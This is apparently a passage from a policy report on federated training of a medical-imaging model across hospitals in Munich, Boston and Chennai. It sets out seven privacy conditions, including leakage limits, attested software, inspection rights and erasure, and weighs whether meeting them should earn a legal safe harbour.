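| Condition | Claim | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and local retention | Each hospital uses its scans only to train this model and deletes the training copies after a fixed period | Legal basis, list of data fields, storage and deletion records | Each hospital's data-protection officer and national regulator |
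| Fixed output types | Only model updates of a set format and agreed performance counts leave | Published format, firewall log, source code | Hospital IT staff and an outside auditor |
| Leakage limit | Results reveal no more than an agreed amount about any patient | Privacy calculation for the whole project, results of attacks on updates and the final model | An independent laboratory |
| Local control of keys and updates | The developer cannot log in, decrypt scans or install software by itself | Account list, key-device log, record of approved updates | Hospital IT staff, with spot checks by the auditor |
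| Attested software | The node runs only the version that all the hospitals approved | Signed hardware statement and a reproducible build | Each hospital before every round |
| Inspection rights | Regulators and auditors can examine each node and its records | Contract terms, access arrangements, reports of past visits | National regulators and a jointly appointed auditor |
| Route for erasure | Deleted patients stop influencing the model by a set date | Deletion record, retraining log, membership test | Hospital and independent laboratory |

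The stated purpose has to comply with the law in three countries. The Munich site might rely on Germany's Health Data Use Act. The Boston site would need patients' authorisation, a waiver from a review board or de-identified data. The Chennai site would need consent or an exemption under India's data protection Act, whose main duties take effect in May 2027.

In every round, the server also sends the combined model back to all three hospitals. If that model contains personal data about patients in Munich, the group is sending those data to India as well as to the United States. A German hospital that signed contract clauses only with the developer would have overlooked the transfers to India.

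A rule can fix the type of output that each site may send. Suppose each hospital trains an adapter with 15 million weights at two bytes each. The firewall can then allow only one 30-megabyte file per round, to one address. This would stop most whole scans from leaving, but someone could still hide a list of names and diagnoses inside the file. Fixing the output type is therefore useful only together with attested software whose code someone has read.

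The leakage limit must cover each patient over the whole project, since a separate limit for each round would let the leakage add up. The independent laboratory can then attack the model and compare the result with the limit. With ε at 2 and δ at zero, an attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of outsiders can correctly flag at most 7.4 percent of the patients in the training data. If the laboratory's attack clearly exceeds that rate, the calculation or the software contains a mistake. If it falls short, the limit may hold, or the attack may have been weak.

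With only three hospitals, secure aggregation stops protecting Munich if Boston and Chennai both reveal their updates to the developer. The contract should forbid hospitals from revealing their updates, but including more hospitals would protect Munich better.

Local control slows the group down. If the developer fixes a security flaw, each hospital has to test and approve the new version, and the three cannot train together while they run different versions. The hospitals could agree to approve or reject urgent fixes within a week.

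Inspection is the hardest condition to meet across borders. Bavaria's data-protection authority has no power to enter a hospital in Chennai, and India's Data Protection Board has no power to enter one in Boston. A jointly appointed auditor could visit all three hospitals, but its power would come from a contract between the hospitals and the developer, so the regulators would have to decide whether to trust its reports. An auditor from another country who checked training records against patients' files would also create the cross-border access that the project was meant to avoid, so it would be safer to use local auditors working from the same checklist.

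Erasure is easier for this group than for the developer of a large language model. A project the size of the German pathology network, which trained its model in less than a day, could retrain from scratch every few months. Retraining may require new safety tests, however, because medical-device regulators can treat the retrained model as a changed product. The hospitals would also have to replace every copy of the old model. Chen and Shu recommend planning for deletion from the start, for example with a shared base model and a separate adapter for each site. If Munich left, the group could discard Munich's adapter, provided the shared base had not also been trained on Munich's data.

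### Should these conditions earn a safe harbour?

Under a legal *safe harbour*, anyone who met a published list of conditions would be presumed to have complied with certain duties. The EU already has narrow versions of this. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, developers who train and test a high-risk system on data from the setting where people will use it should be presumed to comply with the relevant data-governance measure. Under the 2026 amendments, some systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

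Supporters of a safe harbour for local processing can point to the Swedish heart-failure project that stopped after the regulator raised doubts about its model weights. A hospital with one lawyer cannot easily assess gradient inversion and may decide it is safest not to run a project. With a published list of protections, it would know what to buy and what to ask of a developer. A presumption of compliance would also give developers a reason to add protections they could otherwise skip. A company that pays for attested hardware and independent attack tests may now face nearly the same legal uncertainty as one that only promises not to look at the data.

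Opponents can cite HIPAA's safe harbour as an American precedent. It lets a hospital treat records as de-identified once it has removed 18 types of identifier, as long as it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. The list is cheap and easy to apply. But the record can still include a patient's age, state and rare tumour, which together may be enough to identify the person. A list of conditions for federated learning would become outdated sooner, because researchers published several of the most effective attacks on model updates only in 2026.

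The AEPD and the ICO both favour assessing each system on its facts, and the ICO warns that privacy technologies are "not a silver bullet." Companies might also treat the list as permission for anything not on it. None of the seven conditions shows that the training data represent the patients who will use the model. A patient's right to object should not depend on what hardware the hospital bought. Large companies could meet the conditions more easily than small ones, so the rule might strengthen the developers that regulators most want to supervise.

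A limited presumption avoids much of this. It could cover data minimisation and security while leaving the lawful basis, data quality and patients' rights to the ordinary rules. Regulators should be able to set it aside if there is evidence of a leak, and it should expire unless the system passes new attack tests. The GDPR's certification scheme already works somewhat like this. Certificates last at most three years and don't reduce the holder's legal responsibility, although regulators take them into account when setting fines. Hospitals would get less certainty than they want, but they would know which tests to run before training starts.
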